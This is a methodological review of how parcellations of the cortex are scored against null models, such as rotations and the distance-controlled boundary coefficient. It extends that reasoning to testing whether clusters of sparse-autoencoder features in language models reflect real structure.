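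Neighbouring parts of the brain resemble each other in more than their fMRI signals. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks* notes that regions closer together also tend to have more similar nerve connections, cell structure and gene activity. Blurring fMRI data adds to the similarity, but in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance-controlled boundary coefficient*, Zhi, King and colleagues (2022) found that similarity fell with distance even in unblurred data. They suspect that much of the similarity at distances below 5 millimetres comes from interpolation between voxels when the images are aligned, and they attribute the rest to the cortex itself.

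### Two scores that favour small parcels

Researchers usually judge a parcellation by its homogeneity or its silhouette coefficient. Both start from a functional profile for every vertex, which can be its connectivity profile or a list of its responses to a set of tasks. The homogeneity of a parcel is the average correlation between the profiles of its members. For a parcel $P$ with $m$ vertices,

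$$H(P) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j \,\in P} r_{ij}$$

and the homogeneity of the whole map is the average over its parcels. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, weighted this average by parcel size, because otherwise a map with many tiny parcels and a few huge ones gets too high a score. Some groups instead define homogeneity as the percentage of variation among the members' profiles that a single shared pattern, the first principal component, can explain.

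Homogeneity ignores what lies outside the parcel. The silhouette coefficient compares the two sides of a border. For vertex $i$, let $w_i$ be its average dissimilarity ($1-r$) to the other vertices in its parcel, and $b_i$ its average dissimilarity to the vertices in neighbouring parcels. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - w_i}{\max(w_i, b_i)}$$

A vertex's silhouette coefficient is near 1 when the vertex closely resembles its own parcel and hardly resembles the neighbouring ones. It is negative when the vertex resembles a neighbouring parcel more than its own. Arslan and colleagues left distant parcels out of the comparison because their vertices are so dissimilar that almost any map would score well against them.

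Suppose 12 points lie in a row and the correlation between two points $d$ steps apart is $0.8^d$. This row has no borders, but parcels of six neighbouring points still have a homogeneity of 0.62, parcels of three have 0.75, and parcels of two have 0.80. Smaller parcels score higher only because their members are closer together.

Zhi and colleagues showed the same effect on the cortical surface with artificial data. They gave every vertex 34 random values and smoothed these until neighbouring vertices resembled each other about as much as in real recordings. Then they laid hexagonal grids of 42 to 1,002 parcels over the surface at random angles. The data had no systematic borders, but homogeneity and the silhouette coefficient were both well above zero and rose with the number of parcels. In the 162-parcel grid, two vertices in the same parcel were on average 14.5 millimetres apart, and two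 vertices in adjacent parcels were 25.5 millimetres apart, so restricting the silhouette to neighbouring parcels reduces the bias from distance but doesn't remove it.

Splitting a parcel can raise homogeneity even when the pieces belong together. In Arslan and colleagues' comparison, some k-means parcels consisted of several disconnected pieces. Counting each piece as a separate parcel raised homogeneity but lowered the silhouette coefficient, because it put places with similar connectivity in different parcels.

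### Rotating the map

The simplest precaution is to compare only maps with the same number of parcels. *Untamed*, which introduces a new parcellation of the cortex, used data from 1,000 people to compare its 300-parcel map with Schaefer and colleagues' map of the same size, and found no significant difference in homogeneity. Matching the number of parcels makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that either map has better borders than a random map would.

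For that, researchers need random maps that resemble the real one in every respect except where its borders fall. Many obtain them with a method from *Generation and Evaluation of a Cortical Area Parcellation from Resting-State Correlations*, in which Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2016) tested a parcellation made by boundary mapping. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Inflate each hemisphere of the cortex into a sphere, with the parcels drawn on it.
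2. Rotate the parcels by random angles around the three axes while the fMRI data stay in place. Every parcel keeps its size, its shape and its neighbours, but now covers a different piece of cortex.
3. Compute the homogeneity of the rotated map, leaving out parcels that have landed on the medial wall, a part of the hemisphere's inner face with no cortical data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real map with the rotated ones.

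The comparison is either a count of how many rotated maps the real one beats, or a z-score,

$$z = \frac{H_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(H_{\text{rotated}})}{\text{SD}(H_{\text{rotated}})}$$

which expresses the real map's lead in standard deviations of the rotated maps.

A homogeneity value means little without such a baseline. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli* reports 0.92 for a parcellation of one class of nerve fibres and 0.96 for a parcellation of another. Both values are high and only 0.04 apart, but their z-scores against 1,000 random parcellations were 8 and 21.

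The p-values reported with these tests need careful interpretation. *Fine-grained functional parcellation maps of the infant cerebral cortex* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the homogeneity of an 860-parcel map with that of 1,000 randomly placed versions and reported p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Counting how many of 1,000 random maps score as well as the real one can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so the reported value must rest on an assumption about how random scores are distributed far beyond the sampled range.

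Rotation has other weaknesses. Some parts of the cortex are more uniform than others; *Untamed* reports higher homogeneity in parietal and occipital parcels than in frontal ones. A map with large parcels at the back of the brain and small ones at the front could score higher than its rotated copies just because rotation moves the large parcels onto more varied cortex. The z-score also depends on the number of parcels. An average over many parcels usually varies less from one rotation to the next, so the same gain in homogeneity gives a larger z-score for a finer map.

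Researchers can also raise homogeneity by leaving the zones of fastest change unassigned, as boundary mapping often does. Myers, Labonte and colleagues (2023), in *Functional parcellation of the neonatal brain*, tried several cut-offs for newborns, and homogeneity in their external datasets was highest when about half of the cortex belonged to no parcel. They adopted that cut-off. The rotated copies have equally large gaps, but those gaps don't line up with the zones of fastest change, so the real parcellation may score higher partly because of where its gaps are.

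This may help explain the conflicting results on Gordon and colleagues' map. They reported that its parcels were much more homogeneous than a null model with parcels of matching size. Arslan and colleagues, using different data, found the map no better than its rotated copies. But Arslan's group had enlarged the parcels to cover the entire cortex, which put the zones of fastest change back inside them, and had measured homogeneity by average correlation. Either change could have lowered the map's score.

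### Comparing pairs at the same distance

Zhi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the distance-controlled boundary coefficient (DCBC). It matches pairs of vertices instead of parcels, comparing pairs within a parcel only with pairs that are the same distance apart but straddle a border.

Suppose a parcellation has equal numbers of within-parcel and between-parcel pairs, and each pair is either near or far. Near pairs make up 80% of the within-parcel pairs and 20% of the between-parcel pairs.

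| | Correlation of near pairs | Correlation of far pairs | Share of pairs that are near | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within parcels | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Between parcels | 0.58 | 0.18 | 20% | 0.26 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.02 | | 0.26 |

Crossing a border lowers the correlation by only 0.02 at either distance. If the borders had no effect, the raw averages would still differ by 0.24. Yet if every vertex had the raw averages, the silhouette coefficient would be (0.74 − 0.48)/0.74 = 0.35, which most people would take as a sign of moderately good clusters.

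In practice, the researchers measured the distance between two vertices as the shortest path along the cortical surface, sorted the pairs into bins one millimetre wide and ignored pairs more than 35 millimetres apart. For bin $i$, let $\bar r^{\,w}_i$ be the average correlation of its $n^w_i$ within-parcel pairs and $\bar r^{\,b}_i$ that of its $n^b_i$ between-parcel pairs. The coefficient is a weighted average of the differences:

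$$\text{DCBC} = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\bar r^{\,w}_i - \bar r^{\,b}_i), \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{n^w_i\, n^b_i}{n^w_i + n^b_i}$$

The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to the inverse of the variance of the difference in its bin, if one treats the pairs as independent. The rarer kind of pair limits the weight. With 1,000 pairs of each kind in the example, the near bin holds 800 and 200, and the far bin holds 200 and 800. Both bins get a raw weight of 160, so they count equally and the DCBC is 0.02. A bin with 990 pairs of one kind and 10 of the other would get a raw weight of only 9.9. In simulations with one-millimetre bins, the standard deviation of the score was 2.8 times smaller with this weighting than with a plain average.

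For the row of 12 points, every comparison at equal distance gives a difference of exactly zero, however the row is divided. In the artificial cortical data with 1,002 random parcels, sorting the pairs into 2.5-millimetre bins reduced the difference between within-parcel and between-parcel correlations from 0.544 to 0.009. A small bias remained because the within-parcel pairs in each bin are still slightly closer together than the between-parcel pairs. Narrower bins reduce this bias, but if they are too narrow, some contain hardly any pairs and the estimate becomes noisy. Zhi and colleagues chose one-millimetre bins as a compromise.

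### Fifteen parcellations and 34 task conditions

Zhi and colleagues then tested 15 published parcellations, mainly on data from *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery* (King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues, 2019). Each of 24 people spent more than five hours in the scanner on tasks such as finger tapping, mental arithmetic, reading, judging what other people believe and watching films. Each vertex's profile consists of 34 activity estimates, 17 from each of two task sets that have nine tasks in common. None of the parcellations was made from these recordings, so the test measures how well their borders predict changes in new data.

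Neuroscientists often name atlases after their first authors. The table gives scores for nine of the 15 atlases. Each network in the Yeo maps spans both hemispheres, so the 7-network and 17-network maps count as 14 and 34 regions here.

| Parcellation | Made from | Regions | DCBC on task data | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Resting-state fMRI | 130 | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| Yeo-7 | Resting-state fMRI | 14 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
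| Yeo-17 | Resting-state fMRI | 34 | 0.102 | 0.005 |
| Gordon | Resting-state fMRI | 333 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Glasser | Several kinds of data | 360 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Fan | Several kinds of data | 210 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Destrieux | Cortical folds | 150 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| AAL | Cortical folds | 82 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| Desikan | Cortical folds | 70 | −0.022 | 0.003 |

The nine maps made from resting-state data averaged 0.077, and all did clearly better than chance. Borders drawn from scans of people at rest therefore also predict where responses to tasks such as arithmetic or finger tapping change. In the Desikan atlas, vertices in different parcels were slightly more alike than equally distant vertices in the same parcel.

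The exact position of a border varies from person to person, which limits how well a group map can score. To estimate this limit, or noise ceiling, Zhi and colleagues made new parcellations from the task data by spectral clustering. For the upper estimate, they used all 24 people both to make the map and to test it. For the lower one, they made the map from 23 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for everyone. The Power and Yeo maps scored close to these parcellations and in some cases slightly higher, even though they were made from other people's resting scans. The ceiling is therefore not a strict limit. Spectral clustering doesn't maximise the DCBC, and they expect that an algorithm designed to do so would score higher.

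They repeated the test on resting-state scans of 100 people. The Power, Gordon and Yeo-7 maps scored well again, at 0.026, 0.024 and 0.021. These scores are lower mainly because correlations between raw fMRI signals are weak, falling below 0.1 for vertices more than 8 millimetres apart, so scores from different kinds of data are not comparable. Only three resting-state maps beat the parcellation made from the task data.

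Which of the ten Schaefer parcellations looks best, from 100 to 1,000 parcels, depends on the score. In the task data, homogeneity and the silhouette coefficient both rose significantly with the number of parcels, so either score would favor the finest map. The DCBC peaked at around 200 parcels and then declined, and at 1,000 parcels it did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.32). Some borders in the finest map may still be real, because the DCBC is an average over the whole map and many weak borders can mask the effect of a few strong ones. The peak also depends on the data and on the use of a group map, so it doesn't establish how many parcels there should be.

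### What a positive score means

On real data, testing the DCBC against zero can't fully replace the 1,000 rotations that Zhi and colleagues say it makes unnecessary. Different people's brains have many boundaries in roughly the same places. As the researchers point out, a random map will score systematically above zero if it happens to fit these boundaries and below zero if it happens to miss them. A test across 24 people can find either result highly significant. The Destrieux atlas scored five standard errors above zero, but some randomly placed maps may do as well. Rotating an atlas and computing the DCBC each time would show how large a score chance can produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the resting-state maps, since all nine scored well above zero.

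The coefficient can also favour some maps over others. Each parcellation has its own weights across distances, because large parcels contain more distant pairs. These weights bias the comparison only if the effect of crossing a border varies with distance. In the task data the effect grew with distance, which gives coarse maps such as Yeo-7 a small advantage. Zhi and colleagues recommend plotting the difference at each distance before averaging. When they did this, the maps ranked fairly consistently across distances, and the Power map was among the best throughout.

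Researchers also disagree about whether the cortex has sharp borders or changes gradually from place to place. Zhi and colleagues call the question open, but argue that if function varied only in smooth gradients, the DCBC should not be systematically positive on new tasks. Their argument holds if function changes equally fast everywhere and in every direction. But if function changes slowly from front to back and quickly from top to bottom, long parcels running from front to back would have a positive DCBC without any sharp edge, because most pairs of locations within a parcel would lie along the slow direction. A positive score shows that function changes faster across a map's borders than within its parcels, but finding out whether the change is abrupt requires looking at individual borders.

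### Atlases made for other purposes

One objection to judging the anatomical and multimodal atlases by their low scores is that they were not made to predict task responses. The Desikan and Destrieux atlases follow the folds of the cortex, and AAL (Automated Anatomical Labelling) follows its grooves. The Glasser atlas is multimodal, meaning that experts drew its borders using several kinds of measurement: resting-state connectivity, task responses, cortical structure and the content of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. They wanted to find cortical areas in the classical sense, which are defined only partly by similar task responses.

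Zhi and colleagues largely accept this in their discussion. Their example is the central sulcus, the groove that separates the cortex for movement from the cortex for touch. Anatomical atlases put a border there, roughly where the cell structure changes. Functional parcellations usually divide this strip of cortex into foot, hand and mouth zones, and each zone extends across the groove because the movement and touch regions for one body part are active together. In visual cortex, functional parcellations separate central from peripheral vision instead of following the borders between the classical visual areas. A correct anatomical border can therefore lower an atlas's DCBC, which helps explain how the Desikan atlas could score below zero.

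The paper says that its results don't make parcellations based on cell structure less valuable. It describes the search for anatomically consistent regions as unrelated to the search for functionally uniform ones, and sometimes in conflict with it. It also says the parcellations would rank differently if the test data were anatomical. The DCBC formula doesn't require fMRI data, so researchers could compute it from myelin measurements or nerve-fibre connections.

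Arslan and colleagues' results support this defence. They measured how well each parcellation overlapped with some of Brodmann's areas, which the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann defined by cell structure in 1909. Among the group maps, Glasser had the highest overlap for most areas and the anatomical atlases also did well, while Yeo and Power were among the lowest. This nearly reverses the order Zhi and colleagues found. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair in the other direction, because Glasser's makers used prior knowledge of these areas when they drew its borders. Arslan and colleagues also aligned the Brodmann map to each person by cortical folds, which may favour atlases based on folds.

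The defence applies to using these atlases as maps of anatomy, but many researchers use them to reduce fMRI data to parcel averages. A DCBC near zero is a drawback for that purpose, because the average of a parcel that spans the hand and mouth zones describes neither zone well.

### No best method on every criterion

Arslan and colleagues compared 24 group parcellations and 10 methods for parcellating one person's brain. They computed new group maps from one set of 100 people and tested them on another 100. Some of the published atlases came from larger samples that may have included the test subjects, which could have raised those atlases' scores. The simplest map, called Geometric, came from running k-means on the coordinates of the vertices, without any brain activity data.

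| Criterion | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Similar map from new scans or new people | Spectral clustering; Geometric, for single people | k-means |
| Homogeneity and silhouette | k-means | Anatomical atlases |
| Fit to task responses | k-means | Anatomical atlases, for single people |
| Overlap with Brodmann's areas | Glasser and anatomical atlases | k-means, Yeo and Power |
| Telling men's brain networks from women's | No consistent winner | Geometric |

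To measure reproducibility, they matched each parcel $X$ in one map with the parcel $Y$ that overlapped it most in the other, and computed the Dice coefficient, $2|X \cap Y|/(|X|+|Y|)$, which is 1 if the parcels are identical and 0 if they share no vertices. For individual people, Geometric was among the most reproducible methods, because a person's coordinates are the same on every day of scanning. High reproducibility may therefore only mean that a method makes little use of the data. Spectral clustering had a milder form of this problem. It linked only neighbouring vertices and tended to produce parcels of equal size, which made its maps stable but less faithful to the connectivity.

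k-means had fewer spatial constraints and showed the opposite pattern. It gave the most homogeneous parcels for single people and often the best fit to task responses, but its borders moved more from one scan to the next. Part of this movement reflects noise in the scans, which a method that follows the data closely will also follow.

Even measures of the same general kind can give conflicting results. In Arslan and colleagues' group results, the Yeo map was more homogeneous than its rotated copies but had only an average silhouette coefficient. Gordon's map failed the rotation test, yet it had one of the best silhouette scores among the published maps and, in Zhi and colleagues' resting-state data, one of the highest DCBCs. One likely reason is that Gordon's map was made by boundary mapping, which puts borders where connectivity changes fastest. Such maps do better on scores that compare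 the two sides of a border than on one that measures only similarity within parcels.

Arslan and colleagues concluded that no method is best on every criterion, and that the choice should depend on what the map is for. They suggest that almost any available parcellation is adequate for simple network analyses of healthy people. They tested this by predicting a person's sex from the connections between parcels. Predictions were most accurate, at 86%, with the Glasser atlas and with a purely data-driven map of about the same resolution. Anatomical atlases such as AAL did about as well as many maps made from fMRI. A parcellation can therefore be useful for prediction even if its borders do not coincide with changes in function.

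## Do feature clusters reflect more than smooth similarity?

Randomly placed parcels look coherent because neighbouring places on the cortex have similar signals. Features have no physical location, but their decoder directions can be close together or far apart, and features with similar directions tend to fire in the same text. A clustering algorithm will divide such features into groups whether or not gaps separate them. Li and colleagues reported very large results from two significance tests in their study of lobes, so it matters what those tests can rule out.

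### The two significance tests

Li and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that features which often fire together are spread uniformly throughout activation space. They used two tests, one comparing clusters and the other using prediction.

For the comparison, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Each feature then had two labels, its lobe and its direction cluster. They used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the two sets of labels agree, where about 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Then they shuffled the direction labels among the features and measured again. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

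For the prediction, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. They trained it on 80% of the features and tested it on the rest. Then they repeated this with random directions in place of the decoder directions. The real directions did better by 74 standard deviations. They concluded that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

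The number of standard deviations above chance depends on the number of features as well as the strength of the relationship. Suppose both clusterings divide 16,000 features into two equal halves. The adjusted mutual information of shuffled labels then has a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations correspond to a score of only 0.06. Two clusterings would reach that score if they agreed on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations correspond to a score of about 0.16. The result rules out chance but is compatible with a weak relationship.

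Shuffling also treats every feature as independent evidence. If the SAE has split one concept into five features with similar directions, all five will probably fall in the same lobe and the same direction cluster, and the test will count them as five agreements.

### A gradient would pass both tests

Shuffling the labels preserves only the size of each direction cluster. After the shuffle, two features with nearly identical directions are no more likely to share a cluster than two unrelated ones. Using random directions leaves the lobes and the firing patterns intact but removes any connection between a feature's direction and when it fires. Real data will therefore beat both nulls if features with similar directions have appreciably similar firing patterns, whether or not real boundaries separate the clusters.

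The row of 12 points used earlier for the cortex shows this. Let the points be features, and let both the cosine similarity and the co-activation of two features $d$ steps apart be $0.8^d$. The row has no border. Spectral clustering into two groups cuts it in the middle on either measure, so the two clusterings agree perfectly. Only 1 in 462 shuffles of the group labels would agree as well. In a longer row of the same kind, a classifier could also predict a feature's half from its direction, because a feature's nearest neighbours are nearly always in the same half.

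Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) met this problem in *PhysSAE*, which studies small networks trained to solve equations from physics. They compared SAE features with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave, over a grid of points in space and time. They decided against using a null that shuffles a quantity's values over the grid, because shuffling destroys smoothness. Every quantity they examined passed a test against that null by more than five standard deviations.

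Brain researchers avoid the problem by comparing the real map with equally smooth random ones. In *Time-resolved structure-function coupling in brain networks*, Liu, Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) tested whether the link between a region's nerve-fibre connections and its functional connectivity varies equally over time across the brain, a hypothesis much like the one about lobes. They counted a difference between regions only if it exceeded what equally smooth random maps produce.

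Li and colleagues set out to test only for some spatial modularity, and uniform scatter is a reasonable null for that. The outcome was not obvious in advance. Some early work had suggested that networks would spread their features as far apart as possible, nearly at right angles, in which case we could learn little about co-firing from direction. Li and colleagues also formed the lobes without using the directions, and in their abstract they claim only that co-occurring features cluster more than random geometry would predict. However, they motivate the search for lobes with Broca's area and the auditory cortex, which are distinct regions with distinct jobs, and neither test provides evidence on whether lobes are distinct in this way.

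### Directions and firing come from the same autoencoder

A voxel's location is set before scanning starts, but a feature's direction and firing pattern both come from the same training run. For an SAE to rebuild activation vectors well, a feature should fire when the vector has a large component along the feature's direction. Some SAEs, including those Patil and colleagues trained, start training with the decoder as a copy of the encoder. Two features with similar directions will therefore tend to respond to similar activation vectors.

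The sparsity penalty discourages two similar features from firing on the same token, because that would be redundant. But lobes depend on co-firing within blocks of 256 tokens, so two similar features can still count as co-firing when they fire on different tokens of the same block.

Co-firing may also affect the learned directions. If one feature fires only where another does, an SAE can in theory lower its loss by merging the two. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for this in artificial data with known features. None of the 200 trained SAEs merged features, but none recovered all the true features. The median cosine between a learned direction and its best match was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many features were active at once. So merging may be rare in practice, but the learned directions can still match the true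 features poorly.

A single shared component could produce lobes that pass both tests. For example, the activation vectors for computer code may all contain a component that marks them as code. Features that fire on code would then have to help reconstruct that component, so each of their decoder directions would include a little of it. A classifier could use that component to separate the code lobe even if the lobe's features had nothing else in common. Li and colleagues leave open why the structure forms.

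### Null models that keep more

*Predicting Properties of Nodes via Community-Aware Features* (2023) defines a null model as one that matches the data in one specific property and is otherwise random. The property chosen determines which explanation a test can exclude.

Some similarity scores group features merely because they fire rarely. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle which blocks of text each feature fires in, keeping the number of blocks the same, then cluster the shuffled data with the original algorithm and compare the results. A better shuffle also preserves the number of features that fire in each block, because some blocks activate more features than others.

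*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, compared a direction fitted to a model's activations with two nulls. The first was a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations. The second was a direction obtained by shuffling the labels in the training data and repeating the whole fit. The second null was stricter because it includes any effect the fitting procedure itself produces. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels after clustering, so their null doesn't show what spectral clustering does with unstructured data.

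**Document topic.** Suppose 200 of 1,000 blocks contain code, and features A and B each fire independently in half of those blocks and nowhere else. They will fire together in about 50 blocks, compared with the 10 expected from their overall frequencies, giving a phi of 0.44. But among the code blocks, knowing whether A fires doesn't help predict whether B does. Shuffling each feature's firing only among blocks of the same document type preserves this effect of topic. The Pile's source labels would make this null easy to apply to the lobes. If the lobes did no better than the null, they would be grouping features by document type, which might still be useful but would not show that the features work together.

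**Node degree.** In a graph of features, a few hubs may link to a large share of the others. The usual null, the configuration model, keeps each node's number of links $k_i$ and joins nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability $k_i k_j/2m$, where $m$ is the number of edges. *Gene communities in co-expression networks across different tissues* (2023) avoids this formula, partly because the result can exceed 1 for two large hubs. It uses a random graph model that matches each node's expected degree and keeps the probabilities valid. In the graph that Bhalla and colleagues built, with 21 million edges, the formula would give a probability above 1 for two features with more than about 6,500 links each, ten times the average. The gene study also tests each community separately, which makes sense for 814 feature clusters, since some may be real and others not.

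The closest match to the smooth random maps used in brain imaging is a set of random labels that vary smoothly with decoder direction. *Testing for Network Specificity in Brain‐Behavior Associations Using Ordinal Dominance Curves* describes how the program BrainSMASH makes the brain maps. It shuffles the values of a real map, smooths the result and rescales it so that its variogram matches the original. A variogram shows how much the values at two places differ, on average, at each distance. The method needs distances but no surface. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* used distances along the cortex for humans and straight-line distances for animals. For features, the distance could be one minus the cosine similarity, and the value could be the share of a feature's firing that falls on code. Dividing each random map into groups of the same sizes as the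 real lobes would show how well groups based only on a smooth gradient perform.

Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues used a stricter null than uniform scatter. They compared the entropy of the decoder directions with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. The more clumped the directions are, the further their entropy should fall below the Gaussian value. They conclude that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but they also report a smaller gap in those layers, which by their own definition means less clustering. Their entropy estimate also depends on distances between near neighbours, so small families of almost identical features could lower it even if there were no lobes.

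| Null | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cluster labels | Cluster sizes | Direction and co-firing are related |
| Random decoder directions | Lobes and firing patterns | Direction carries some information about the lobe |
| Firing shuffled over all blocks | Each feature's frequency | Features fire together more than frequency predicts |
| Firing shuffled within document types | Frequency in each type of text | Co-firing goes beyond topic |
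| Random graph with the same degrees | Number of links per feature | Clusters are denser than hubs alone would produce |
| Equally smooth random labels | The link between direction and label | Groups fit the data better than a typical gradient |

Drawing the random directions with a realistic covariance would not make the prediction test stricter. Directions assigned to features at random carry no information about the lobes, whatever their distribution, so the classifier would still perform at chance.

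### A similarity-matched test

The DCBC compares within-parcel pairs only with between-parcel pairs that are the same distance apart. This report proposes the following counterpart for features, which no published results support.

1. Divide the documents into two halves, and form the clusters using only the first half.
2. On the second half, compute phi for every pair of features that fire often enough to give a stable value.
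3. Sort the pairs into cells by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and by how often each of the two features fires.
4. In each cell $c$, take the average phi of the $n^w_c$ pairs within clusters, $\bar\phi^{\,w}_c$, and subtract that of the $n^b_c$ pairs between clusters, $\bar\phi^{\,b}_c$.
5. Average these differences over the cells, using the weights of Zhi and colleagues:

$$S = \sum_c \omega_c\,(\bar\phi^{\,w}_c - \bar\phi^{\,b}_c), \qquad \omega_c \propto \frac{n^w_c\, n^b_c}{n^w_c+n^b_c}$$

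Without matching on frequency, clusters of equally common features could score well merely because such pairs can reach a higher phi.

For the row of 12 features, $S$ is exactly zero, because all pairs with the same cosine similarity have the same co-activation. The gradient that passes both published tests therefore fails this one. A positive score would show that features in the same cluster fire together more than their directions and frequencies predict.

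Clusters formed from co-activation, though, can easily get a positive score. The model and the SAE are the same for both halves of the text, so pairs with an unusually high phi in one half will usually have a high phi in the other. Held-out text protects against sampling noise but does not remove this similarity between the halves. If co-activation depends on topic as well as direction, and topics change gradually from one to the next, clusters will score above zero even if there is no boundary between them. One remedy is to compute phi separately within each document type. Another is to compare $S$ with the scores of clusters made from the random data described above, rather than with zero.

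Clustering features by their decoder directions alone would give a cleaner test, because the clustering would not use the firing counts, although the SAE had access to them. A positive score would mean that features in the same cluster fire together more than the similarity of their directions would predict.

The analogy with the cortex is weak in several ways. Features do not lie on a surface, but the DCBC can be calculated without one; *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets* computed it from straight-line distances between voxels. The number of dimensions is a bigger problem. About two-thirds of random pairs of directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. If the directions of 16,000 features were random, only about 100 of their 128 million pairs would have a cosine above 0.1. Real directions are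 less evenly spread, but most pairs will still lie near zero and would dominate a score weighted by the number of pairs. Zhi and colleagues left distant pairs out of their comparison. A feature study would need a similar cut-off, perhaps a cosine of 0.1, and should report the result for each level of similarity.

A cosine also reduces thousands of possible differences to a single number. A map of the cortex can score above zero without a sharp border if function changes quickly in one direction and slowly in another. Feature space has far more directions in which this can happen. One could look for a gap between two clusters by projecting their features onto the line between the clusters' centres. Few features should fall near the middle if the clusters are separate groups, but many should if they divide a gradient. The centres should be computed from different features than the ones projected,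 because in so many dimensions even an arbitrary split partly separates the points that define it.

### Randomised networks as a null

All the nulls so far alter the clusters, the firing patterns or the directions. Researchers can also randomise the network itself and repeat the whole analysis. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 60,000 tests of noise at a threshold of 0.001, about 60 will come out positive.

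Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has similar artefacts. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights set at random, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier, or probe, predicted this better than chance. A likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so the average retains some information about which words the sentence contains.

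They propose a formal test. Choose a statistic $T$ for the finding, compute it for the real network, then repeat the analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the count is the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one. For feature clusters, $T$ could be the agreement between lobes and directions, or the similarity-matched score $S$. Each randomised network would need its own SAE and its own clustering.

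Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 20 randomised networks. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT was far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the usual 0.05 level. The failures are therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, and for sentiment the later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks.

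The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from a small language model's activations for their names. For this task, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token. The embeddings alone explained about 12% of the variation in the coordinates. The trained model's final layers outperformed the randomised ones by about 25 standard deviations.

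### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
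- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature from passages on which it fired. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally well, while the control was near chance. Training made more difference in the smallest models. Unlike the randomised networks, the control gives the same token a new vector every time, which suggests that consistent token vectors are enough for a good score.

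Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In randomised models most features still responded to only one or a few tokens. They argue that average interpretability scores don't prove that SAEs learn anything from a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing.

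These results suggest that a random network might well have a code lobe too. Its features for semicolons and for the word "return" would still fire in the same blocks, because the text is the same. The agreement between lobes and directions is harder to predict. With random embeddings, the two tokens start with unrelated vectors, but even a random attention layer mixes in information from nearby tokens, which could give the features of code something in common. Clustering features from a fully random network, an otherwise random network with trained embeddings, and the trained model would show how much of the lobe structure comes from the text, the embeddings and the later layers. Li and colleagues did not include this comparison.

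### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE but not the language model. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where the lobes were found, but trained their own, larger SAEs. In one version they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder directions instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

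The soft-frozen SAEs came close to normal ones on every measure. For one type of SAE, the soft-frozen version had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal version. For another, it explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. But the soft-frozen SAEs' directions were far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, which is about 30 times the typical cosine between two random directions in this space.

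SAEs with fully fixed decoders did worse than the normal SAE on some measures. They explained 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for the normal SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73, on a test of targeted edits to the model's factual answers. On a test of how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, one of them matched the normal SAE's score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

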